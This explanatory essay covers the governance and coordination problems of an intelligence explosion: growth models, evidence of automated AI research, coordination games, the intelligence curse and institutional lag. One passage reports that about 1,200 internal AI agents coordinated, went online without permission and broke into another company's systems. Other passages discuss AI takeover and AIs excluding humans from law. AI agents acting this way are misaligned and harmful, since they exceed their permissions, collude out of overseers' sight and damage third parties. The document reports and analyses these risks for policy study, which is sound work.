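# Governance and Coordination Problems Raised by an Intelligence Explosion

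## What an intelligence explosion is and how likely one looks

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress so sharp that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. It could begin once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it has recently become a practical concern for governments because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now use those systems to write most of their code and carry out part of their research. A broader term, recursive self-improvement, covers every case in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, including cases where the gains soon dwindle. An explosion's effects on laws, institutions and relations between states would depend heavily on its speed.

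### Good's argument and the modern version

The British mathematician I. J. Good put the argument forward in 1965, in a passage that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as a starting point. It runs like this:

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
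2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and so on. (Good leaves this step implicit.)
5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument is weakest between its fourth and fifth steps. Suppose the first machine improves on its designer by half a unit, the next machine improves on the first by a quarter, the next by an eighth, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, yet the total gain never reaches one unit. Good's argument leads to a sequence of better machines but does not specify how much each one adds or how long each one takes to build, and most of the later debate is about those two quantities.

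Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, replace Good's single machine with a workforce. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the loop they describe, AI systems that are good at research enlarge the effective number of researchers, and this larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. They concentrate on a software-driven explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and methods on a fixed stock of chips. Better software can be used in research almost at once, whereas better hardware must first be made in factories.

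The AI research workforce could be very large. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would provide 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. By comparison, today's frontier developers employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost no more to run than current ones, and it does not account for how well millions of copies would divide up the work.

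### The growth equation

To say how fast the loop would run, researchers borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, or more often for the efficiency of their software. Then

dA/dt = k · A^p

In words, the rate at which A changes equals a constant k times A raised to some power p.

- If p is below 1, A goes on growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
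- If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve climbs towards a vertical line: a date at which A would be infinite.

The power p depends on two numbers in the model that Chan and colleagues use, dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour. The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers contribute, given that they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The number β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. E then rises in proportion to A, and p becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

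Chan and colleagues express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If research labour grows steadily, each doubling of it eventually produces r doublings of software quality. Under full automation, doubling software quality also doubles research labour, so progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, and fades if r is below 1.

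Ord uses r for the power p rather than for the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.25, the ratio would be 2 and the power 1.25. Both rise above 1 when λ exceeds β, so "explosive if r is above 1" holds under either definition, but values of r from papers that define it differently are not comparable. Below, r always means the ratio.

The best available estimates of its value come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of people publishing in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all in the explosive range. Averaging the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency,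 progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

### Why the generation time matters

That calculation breaks down if it is continued, because the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into less than 19 months. Nobody expects infinite capability in 2028, and Ord asks what would have to be true for growth even to move in that direction.

His answer turns on the generation time, the time that one round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in steps. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI researchers took over the job of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the researchers would then work twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, and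 so on. All the steps together add up to four years, at which point the model blows up. But suppose no step can ever take less than a week. Then only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, each adds a finite amount, and A stays finite however large the jumps are. Growth towards a vertical line therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and to do so fast enough. (Steps of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit.)

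Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a lower limit. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training process takes months. Rewriting the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, can take seconds, but a loop that improves only the scaffold would soon run out of things to improve. In Ord's picture, growth is first exponential at human speed, then the growth rate climbs as machines take over the research, then growth is exponential at machine speed, and finally it plateaus.

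This limit still leaves room for a large acceleration. If progress settled at ten times the present pace, the world would see a decade's worth every year without growth ever becoming vertical, and for a legislature or a treaty body that would be fast enough to count as an explosion. But the same limit makes the more dramatic forecasts less plausible. By the ninth doubling in the calculation above, software quality doubles about every two weeks. If training a successor still took three months, each generation would have to be about 64 times better than its predecessor to keep that pace.

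### The case against an explosion

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. A sceptic can build a substantial argument on each.

In chips, farming and drug development, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. The estimates of r are meant to capture this effect, so the argument is over how far to trust them. Two of the three 90 percent intervals reach well below 1, one of them down to 0.38. Counting authors is a crude measure of research labour. Compute was also growing very fast in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower with chips held fixed. The average λ of 1.40 also looks odd,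 since the economic theory behind the equation normally caps λ at 1 because doubling the researchers should at most double the output. Capping it here while leaving β alone would bring r down to 0.99. (A proper re-estimate would probably change β as well, but this simple arithmetic gives an idea of how easily r could fall below 1.) Other errors make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, and a smarter researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

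Limited compute is probably the strongest objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion. If a laboratory gained a million tireless researchers but no more chips, they would have ideas at once but would have to test them on chips that are already busy. Small experiments may mislead them about what works at full scale. If informative experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck, because they make the experiments and the training runs more efficient by the same factor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in 2025, and Chan and colleagues accept the implication that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion would be impossible under that condition. We don't know whether the condition holds. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs to large ones with some success, and a bigger research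 workforce might learn to do it better.

Tasks that are hard to automate also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their present speed, research would go only ten times faster. Theoretical work by Tom Davidson and colleagues suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, but nobody has measured which tasks will remain hard to automate. Training time is another limit, since a frontier training run can take three months or more. Ways around this, such as improving the same model repeatedly after training, are untested at the scale an explosion would need.

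Ord also questions what would grow in an intelligence explosion. The standard models track efficiency, so strictly they describe an explosion in AI labour. Recent progress has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that excels at tasks without such a check, and the data, the type of chip or the type of algorithm could stall growth well short of any physical limit. On this view, an explosion could plausibly be confined to checkable work. It would still matter a great deal, because much of AI research is checkable.

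### How far automation has gone

The first half of the loop is already under way. Chan and colleagues collect figures from the companies themselves. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI describes AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, with agents that help to train, evaluate and secure future models. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from Chan's institute, reports that by September OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take staff days. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

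The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of progress, because people produce more of anything that becomes easier to produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for the evaluation group METR, estimated that this plausibly implied a gain of somewhat more than two times per researcher.

The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's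 version of a combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

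Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Reporting duties might give governments access to such evidence.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling overall progress implies speeding up research labour roughly tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra reasons that capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The final estimate is slightly higher because it allows for ideas having become harder to find in the meantime. Anthropic had earlier suggested that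 doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, or around 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess of about five times.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, within a year. The dispute is over whether it will compound. Handing more research to machines will raise the pace for a while even when r is below 1, and the gain fades only after the handover is complete. A doubled pace would therefore be expected both early in an explosion and on the way to a one-off boost. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.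 A large further acceleration within a few years now looks like a serious possibility, and growth towards a vertical line looks unlikely. Where the outcome falls between those two depends mostly on whether research can keep speeding up without more chips, and nobody has yet run the experiments that would settle that.

### What a coordination problem is

Fast progress would be easier to handle if everyone could agree on a sensible pace, but often they cannot, even when they want the same thing. In a coordination problem, each party acts on its own incentives and so helps produce a result that all of them would prefer to avoid.

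Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a new AI system. Each can spend three months testing it or skip the tests. If both test, each gets a result it values at 3. If both skip, customers run into faults and each gets 1. If only one skips, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. Alder reasons that skipping gets it 4 instead of 3 if Birch tests, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch skips, so it skips. Birch reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3, even if neither is reckless or mistaken.

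A promise to test would not be enough alone, because each company would still gain by breaking it. They need a contract with penalties, a regulator, or a long enough series of dealings to make keeping the promise worth more than breaking it. All of these take time to set up, and they work only if an agreement can leave both companies better off. If Birch valued an untested market at 5, it would have no reason to sign, and the two companies would have an ordinary conflict of interest.

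## Why the problems would be political as well as economic

Economists have long studied ways out of a trap like Alder and Birch's. Perhaps, then, an intelligence explosion would be a very large economic shock that would hurt workers and benefit owners, but that existing courts, taxes and markets could handle. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the closest family of views the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect machines to take over some or nearly all human work, while people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

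### The case that law and markets would cope

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University made a similar argument in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. World output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial one. The move from hunting to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the move from farming to industry about 60 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which doesn't quite follow from these figures.) The most likely cause would be machines that do most mental work as well as people, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries and no other single improvement would affect enough of the economy. Hanson had computer copies of human brains in mind, but the argument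 applies to any cheap substitute for human labour.

Hanson compares tasks to a landscape in which water covers the tasks that machines do best, and the water rises as machines improve. When machines take over a task, somebody loses a job, but related tasks that people still do become more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, ruined saddle makers but enriched car designers. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. If the water reached a wide plateau, many jobs would disappear at once, and if it covered everything, most people could no longer live on their wages. The wealth of those who own land, or businesses that build or supply machines, would grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson thinks any small part of that wealth could keep people in comfort.

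This assumes that no single owner ends up with everything. Whether one could was the main subject of the debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought one AI system might improve itself from insignificance to world dominance in about a week. Hanson calculated that this would take some sixty doublings of its capability, far more than anything on record. Tools usually improve through thousands of small insights from many builders and users. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's team invented the computer mouse while building tools to help it build better tools. The team seemed ideally placed to gain a runaway lead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Where ideas spread easily between firms and firms need each other's products, Hanson expects growth to be shared among many firms,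 within a system of peace and property in which "local winners only rarely hurt others much by spending their gains".

Far more capable machines might not respect human property. In *Prefer law to values*, Hanson compares people living among such machines to retirees choosing a country. Retirees need neighbours who obey the law and leave their savings alone, and it matters much less whether those neighbours share their values. If the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, people could live comfortably on their savings, though they would have a marginal place in a very rich world. In a 2019 conversation with the research group AI Impacts, Hanson doubted that people had to coordinate on anything big ahead of time.

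The retirement picture depends on the machines needing a law that also covers people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that, at first glance, a powerful creature takes someone's property if it is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. As human output becomes negligible, only the cost of taking protects the owner. Hanson hopes this cost stays high because theft would damage a legal system that every machine relies on. Yudkowsky replied that advanced AI systems could coordinate well enough to write people out of the law and keep it for themselves. History lends this reply some support, since colonial powers ran careful property law for settlers while taking land from everyone else. Hanson also predicts in his article that fast machine organisations would push slow human committees and regulators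 to the margins, including some of the people who would have to defend the retirees' savings.

### What economists' models hold fixed

Economists can say a good deal about growth, wages and the share of income that goes to capital. A simple version of the standard model is

Y = K^α · (H + M)^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour, and M is machine labour that can replace human labour one for one. If α is 0.4, labour earns 60 percent of income, close to what it has earned in the United States for over a century. With nine machine workers for every human one, the share of income that people earn by working falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. The effect on the wage depends on capital. If K grows tenfold, as total labour has, output also grows tenfold and the wage stays the same. If K doesn't grow, output rises about fourfold and the wage falls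 by 60 percent.

Either way, most people's place in the economy comes to depend on what they own. The same is true in Hanson's growth model, where human incomes could rise rapidly "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital", as quoted in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009).

Nothing in the equation keeps that fraction constant. K belongs to its owners because courts and police will act against anyone who seizes it. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* points out that economists typically assume people follow their interests at each moment, which leaves out threats and commitments. Yet property rests on a commitment to punish thieves even when the punishment costs society more than the theft did. Economists can usually take such things as given, because the courts change little over the period covered by, for example, a study of tariffs.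 During an intelligence explosion, the courts, the tax base and the balance of military power could all change along with wages. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the singularity and the risk of human extinction among the topics that economists have neglected.

### Harms that cross borders

The textbook remedy for harm to bystanders is to charge whoever causes it the full cost. Suppose releasing a new AI system would bring its home country gains worth 10, with expected damage of 4 at home and 16 abroad. The world as a whole would lose 10, but the home country would gain 6, so its government would allow the release. A tax of 20 would stop it, but no existing authority could levy such a tax on behalf of everyone affected.

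The other countries could pay the home country 8 to hold back. This would leave everyone better off, since the home country would have 8 instead of 6 and the others would lose 8 instead of 16. But each of the paying countries would rather let the rest pay, and none can be sure that the home country will keep its word. Nor can they wait and sue afterwards if the damage is a pandemic, because no company could cover the bill. Chan and colleagues add that defences may lag badly in such cases, because a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to make, ship and inject each dose of a vaccine.

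AI systems can harm outsiders without being released. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI made public in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 of the company's internal agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests, but they coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The two companies could deal with this through ordinary channels. If the agents had broken into a hostile foreign government's systems instead, the incident would have caused a diplomatic crisis.

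### A state that no longer needs its workers

Compensating people who lose their jobs should be easy in theory if the economy is growing fast. In a hypothetical country, national income triples while four AI companies take over most production, and the government taxes all income at 30 percent throughout.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
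| Income of the four AI companies | 0 | 2,400 |
| Other income from capital | 400 | 450 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60 percent | 5 percent |
| Share of revenue from the AI companies | 0 percent | 80 percent |

The government has 600 more to spend. It could replace all 450 of the lost wages and have 150 left without raising any tax rate. By the usual economic test, everyone could be better off.

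The government's reasons to pay have changed, however. A school programme that raised wages by a tenth would once have brought in 18 a year in extra tax, and would now bring in 4.5. A strike by a tenth of the workforce would once have cost the treasury 6 percent of its revenue in lost tax on wages, and would now cost it half a percent. If one of the four AI companies moved abroad, the treasury would lose 20 percent of its revenue, so ministers would have good reason to listen to that company. If the companies had been foreign from the start, the country would have had the unemployment without most of the revenue, and no world treasury exists to make up the difference.

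Since 2025 this argument has been called the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of many oil and mineral states to neglect their people. A government that gets its income from oil needs wells, pipelines and guards, and gains little from an educated, taxable population. A government or company that got its income from AI would have even less reason to invest in people, because oil, unlike AI, takes some workers to extract and eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

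*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to tax policy and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But it also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head and an equally long-lived autocrat. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced, arguing that those who feared revolt used welfare to placate their people. Norway avoided the curse differently, because it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund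 now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

So resource income alone doesn't settle how a government treats its people, and the strong version of the intelligence curse, in which neglect follows automatically, is wrong. Democratic governments also answer to votes. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and rarely strike, yet politicians court them, which is a good reason to expect established democracies to share at least some of the gains. But pensioners' votes count because the people who staff the army, the police and the civil service accept election results. If machines did that work, a ruler would need far fewer people's cooperation to ignore a vote, and would have less to fear from the kind of revolt that worried the sultan of Oman. (Such a ruler might also come to power by a deliberate seizure, which is a separate danger.) Giving citizens shares in AI companies would help with their incomes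 and give them a legal claim that later governments might hesitate to cancel, but the safety of that claim would depend on the courts.

### Gradual disempowerment

People matter to the treasury because it depends on their work, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to the economy and culture as well as the state. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, so one that fails to support its people's basic needs eventually breaks down. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important than deliberate steering, and harder to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

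If machines do the work, the economy no longer depends on human workers, and people lose much of their ability to steer it deliberately. Strikers whom a machine can replace have no leverage, and people without wages have little to spend. Competition drives this process, which doesn't require any AI system to rebel or deceive anyone. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses to a firm that doesn't. The winners can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process down.

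In the mildest outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are wealthy but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces. In the worst, machines outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford basic needs, even though the economy is booming. The researchers see no concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. Their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but one could compress the process into a few years.

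Many economists would object that people own companies, so even if four families owned all the AI companies, production would still follow the wishes of humans, though very few of them. That would be extreme inequality, which is bad but familiar, and taxes can reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners compete too, and that an owner who tries to follow decisions made too fast for any person to check will fall behind one who delegates. It is hard to say how far this would go. Shareholders already control companies whose daily decisions they never see, through accounts, auditors and the power to dismiss managers. Whether those tools would still work on a company run by machines depends a great deal on whether the machines report honestly.

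In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that every feedback loop in the argument makes things worse, as though people would watch themselves lose their jobs and influence without organising. People responded to past technologies with unions, protest movements and new laws. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a public convinced that superintelligence is near could cause upheaval whether or not it is.

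This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that companies and states would use their growing influence to weaken it. In an intelligence explosion, people might also have only a few years to organise before their labour lost its value. Labour movements took decades to win the vote and the welfare state, and they won them while employers still needed workers.

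### Decisions that no market prices

If one company builds superintelligence, everyone will live in a world with it. People therefore can't make that choice individually, as they can when deciding whether a car is worth its price.

Markets also handle the largest risks badly. Suppose investors expect enormous profits from a system that carries a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. That risk barely lowers the share price, because no shareholder would survive to bear the loss. Insurance fails for the same reason, since nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. An economist could instead ask people how much they would pay to avoid the risk and add up the answers. But the rich can offer more than the poor, and future generations can offer nothing, so somebody would have to make a political decision about how much weight to give each group.

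The same goes for the legal status of machine minds. Hanson's article lists several possibilities, including slaves of their owners and free workers deep in debt, and leaves the choice to local politics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes the rights of digital beings among the hard-to-reverse decisions that would arise in quick succession.

### How singularity writers have treated government

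The writers who made the singularity famous mostly saw that it would raise political problems, but they disagreed about whether governments could do anything useful. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was among the most pessimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that human competitiveness makes the event inevitable if it is technically possible. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government which bans it only ensures that someone else develops it first. This is Alder and Birch's problem on the scale of nations. Like their version, it shows why a ban by one country would fail but leaves open whether countries could enforce one together. Vinge still thought people could make a better outcome more likely by influencing how the singularity begins.

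Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, addressed bans more directly in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil answered that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supported heavy spending on defences and narrow prohibitions, for example on tiny machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Governments would have to inspect laboratories to enforce such prohibitions. This approach helps less with superintelligence, against which Kurzweil conceded that no absolute protection exists.

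In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave governments almost no part in the decisive moment. If the first self-improving system could pull ahead of the world in days, the outcome would depend on the goals its builders had given it. He still cared about political order afterwards, and found a future of many uncontrolled powers abhorrent because they would waste vast resources defending themselves and nobody could stop the cruellest from torturing captive minds. If no system could pull ahead that quickly, his fallback was a kind of constitution for digital minds, with the highest authority under majority vote. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for governments to act much earlier, through an international ban on large training runs.

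In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom framed the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky as a comparison between the leading project's head start over its rivals and the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the head start is six months and the transition takes a week, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. It may then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule all rivals, and could use it to form a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making body. If the transition takes five years, several projects go through it at the same time, governments have time to notice and intervene, and the outcome is closer to what Hanson expected.

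Recent evidence suggests that leads are short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. An explosion limited by training times would probably last longer than that, which supports Hanson's picture of many competitors. But a lead of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a rival four months behind would lack advances that would take more than three years at the present rate.

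## Decisions that come faster than institutions can take them

If technology advanced at ten times today's pace, a government that took four months to reach a decision would fall behind by the equivalent of more than three years of progress at today's pace. Few legislatures, regulators or treaty bodies make major decisions within four months.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, is about this mismatch and covers technology in general as well as AI. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of mental work AI systems can do was growing more than twentyfold a year in early 2025. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI systems do 0.01, and that the human figure grows by 4 percent a year and the AI figure twentyfold. The yearly total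 goes from 100 to 104, then 112, then 192, then about 1,700. AI adds little in the first two years, but by the fourth it does more than nine tenths of the research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they think AI could overtake all human researchers even if it improved at half its recent rate. Their easiest claim to dispute is that more research would lead to more technology, since many fields also need laboratories, factories and permits. They accept that progress would be fastest where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower in particle physics or drug development.

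To illustrate the change, they imagine that everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 had happened by 1935. Events occur in the same order, but each comes a tenth as long after the start of 1925. The first Moon landing, which took place 44 and a half years after that date, moves to the middle of 1929.

| Interval | Actual length | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima | 3 years | 3 and a half months |
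| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |
| President Kennedy learns of the missiles, then announces a blockade | just over 6 days | 15 hours |

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the American deliberations and later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". Even without such a deadline, the president put the risk of escalation to war at between one in three and one in two, according to Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research topics on governing very fast growth.

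AI could have shortened the time Kennedy had to decide during the Cuban missile crisis, though it would not have made his advisers argue faster or Soviet ships cross the Atlantic sooner. American officials wanted to act before Soviet crews finished building the missile sites, work that took days. If machines could have finished the sites overnight, Kennedy would have had only one night, even if his advisers needed longer.

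If human thought sped up along with everything else, the same events would happen, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances as it did but people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have to understand nuclear weapons and decide what to do about them in that limited time.

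### Ten grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if the way people handle it would change the expected value of the future by at least a tenth of a percent. Their list has ten headings:

- AI takeover, in which AI systems with aims of their own disempower people
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones
- concentration of power, for example under a ruler whose soldiers and civil servants are machines
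- lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse
- AI agents and digital minds, including who is liable for an agent's actions and whether some AI systems deserve rights
- claims to territory and resources in space
- competitive pressures that reward whichever company or country takes the most risks
- damage to public reasoning, for example from AI systems built to persuade
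- abundance, where the danger is that people waste or hoard enormous gains
- developments that nobody has thought of yet

A competent government could probably cope with most of these one at a time, over decades. In an accelerated decade, the same few hundred ministers, diplomats and senior officials would face several at once. They could not simply divide up the work, because a good answer to one problem can make another worse. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would also concentrate power. Giving rights to digital minds might reduce their reasons for seizing power by force but might also rule out some of the methods people use to keep AI systems under control.

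### Why uneven acceleration matters more than speed

Suppose hostile laboratories release a new pathogen every ten months. Designing a vaccine takes two months, and testing, making and distributing it takes another eight. At any moment, the public faces one pathogen without a vaccine.

Now suppose AI makes research ten times faster, and a new pathogen appears every month. Designing a vaccine takes six days, but testing, manufacture and injection still take eight months. The public faces about eight pathogens at once, even though the defenders have become ten times faster at everything a computer can do. The extra danger in this example comes entirely from the steps that stayed slow. If they had sped up as well, each vaccine would be ready in a month and people would face one pathogen at a time, as before.

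Chan and colleagues expect cyber defence to be closer to the case where everything speeds up, because an AI system could find a flaw in a program, write the repair and send it out as fast as another system could attack. They add that human procedures could still slow the defenders down. A hospital, for example, may wait for a quiet weekend to restart its servers, while an attacker can strike at any time. The order in which abilities arrive matters too, since a model that can help design pathogens could appear before anyone has adequate safeguards against its misuse.

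Public institutions, like vaccine factories, are harder to speed up than software. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The notice gives outsiders time to prepare and attend, but a delay that matters little in an ordinary year does great harm in a pandemic.

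### Legal clocks at ten times the pace

Chan and colleagues think AI progress could reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks, and fixed periods in law and politics would cover far more change than they were meant to.

| Fixed period | AI progress it would cover, at today's rate |
|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York's limit for reporting a critical AI safety incident, from 2027) | 30 days |
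| 15 days (California's limit) | 150 days |
| A one-year public inquiry | 10 years |
| A four-year term of office | 40 years |

The lower rows are the most speculative, because nobody knows whether such a pace could last for years. The figures also cover only AI software, and housing or farming would change much less. The comparison is still useful because the 15-day limit is so short. California would have to cut it to 36 hours to keep a regulator no further behind than it is today. A company could meet that deadline, but the regulator would find it harder to read, understand and act on the report at a similar speed.

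Delays before a law takes effect are a bigger problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on the day AI took over all AI research, the entire climb to ten times today's pace would happen before those measures started. By the end of the wait, software efficiency would have doubled nine times, to about 500 times its starting level.

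Most of that acceleration would come late. On the same estimates, progress would be about one and a half times as fast as today after six months, almost three times after a year, about five times after fifteen months, and more than ten times after seventeen. Officials conducting an annual review would find a marked but manageable speed-up, but their report would be badly out of date by the time they published it. Legislators who waited for unmistakable evidence would have only a few months left to act on it.

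If Congress passed a law well before full automation, the delay before it took effect would pass while AI was still advancing at an ordinary pace. Alternatively, legislators could write the law to take effect as soon as a measured event occurs, such as AI doing a set share of AI research.

### Leaving the problems to later AI

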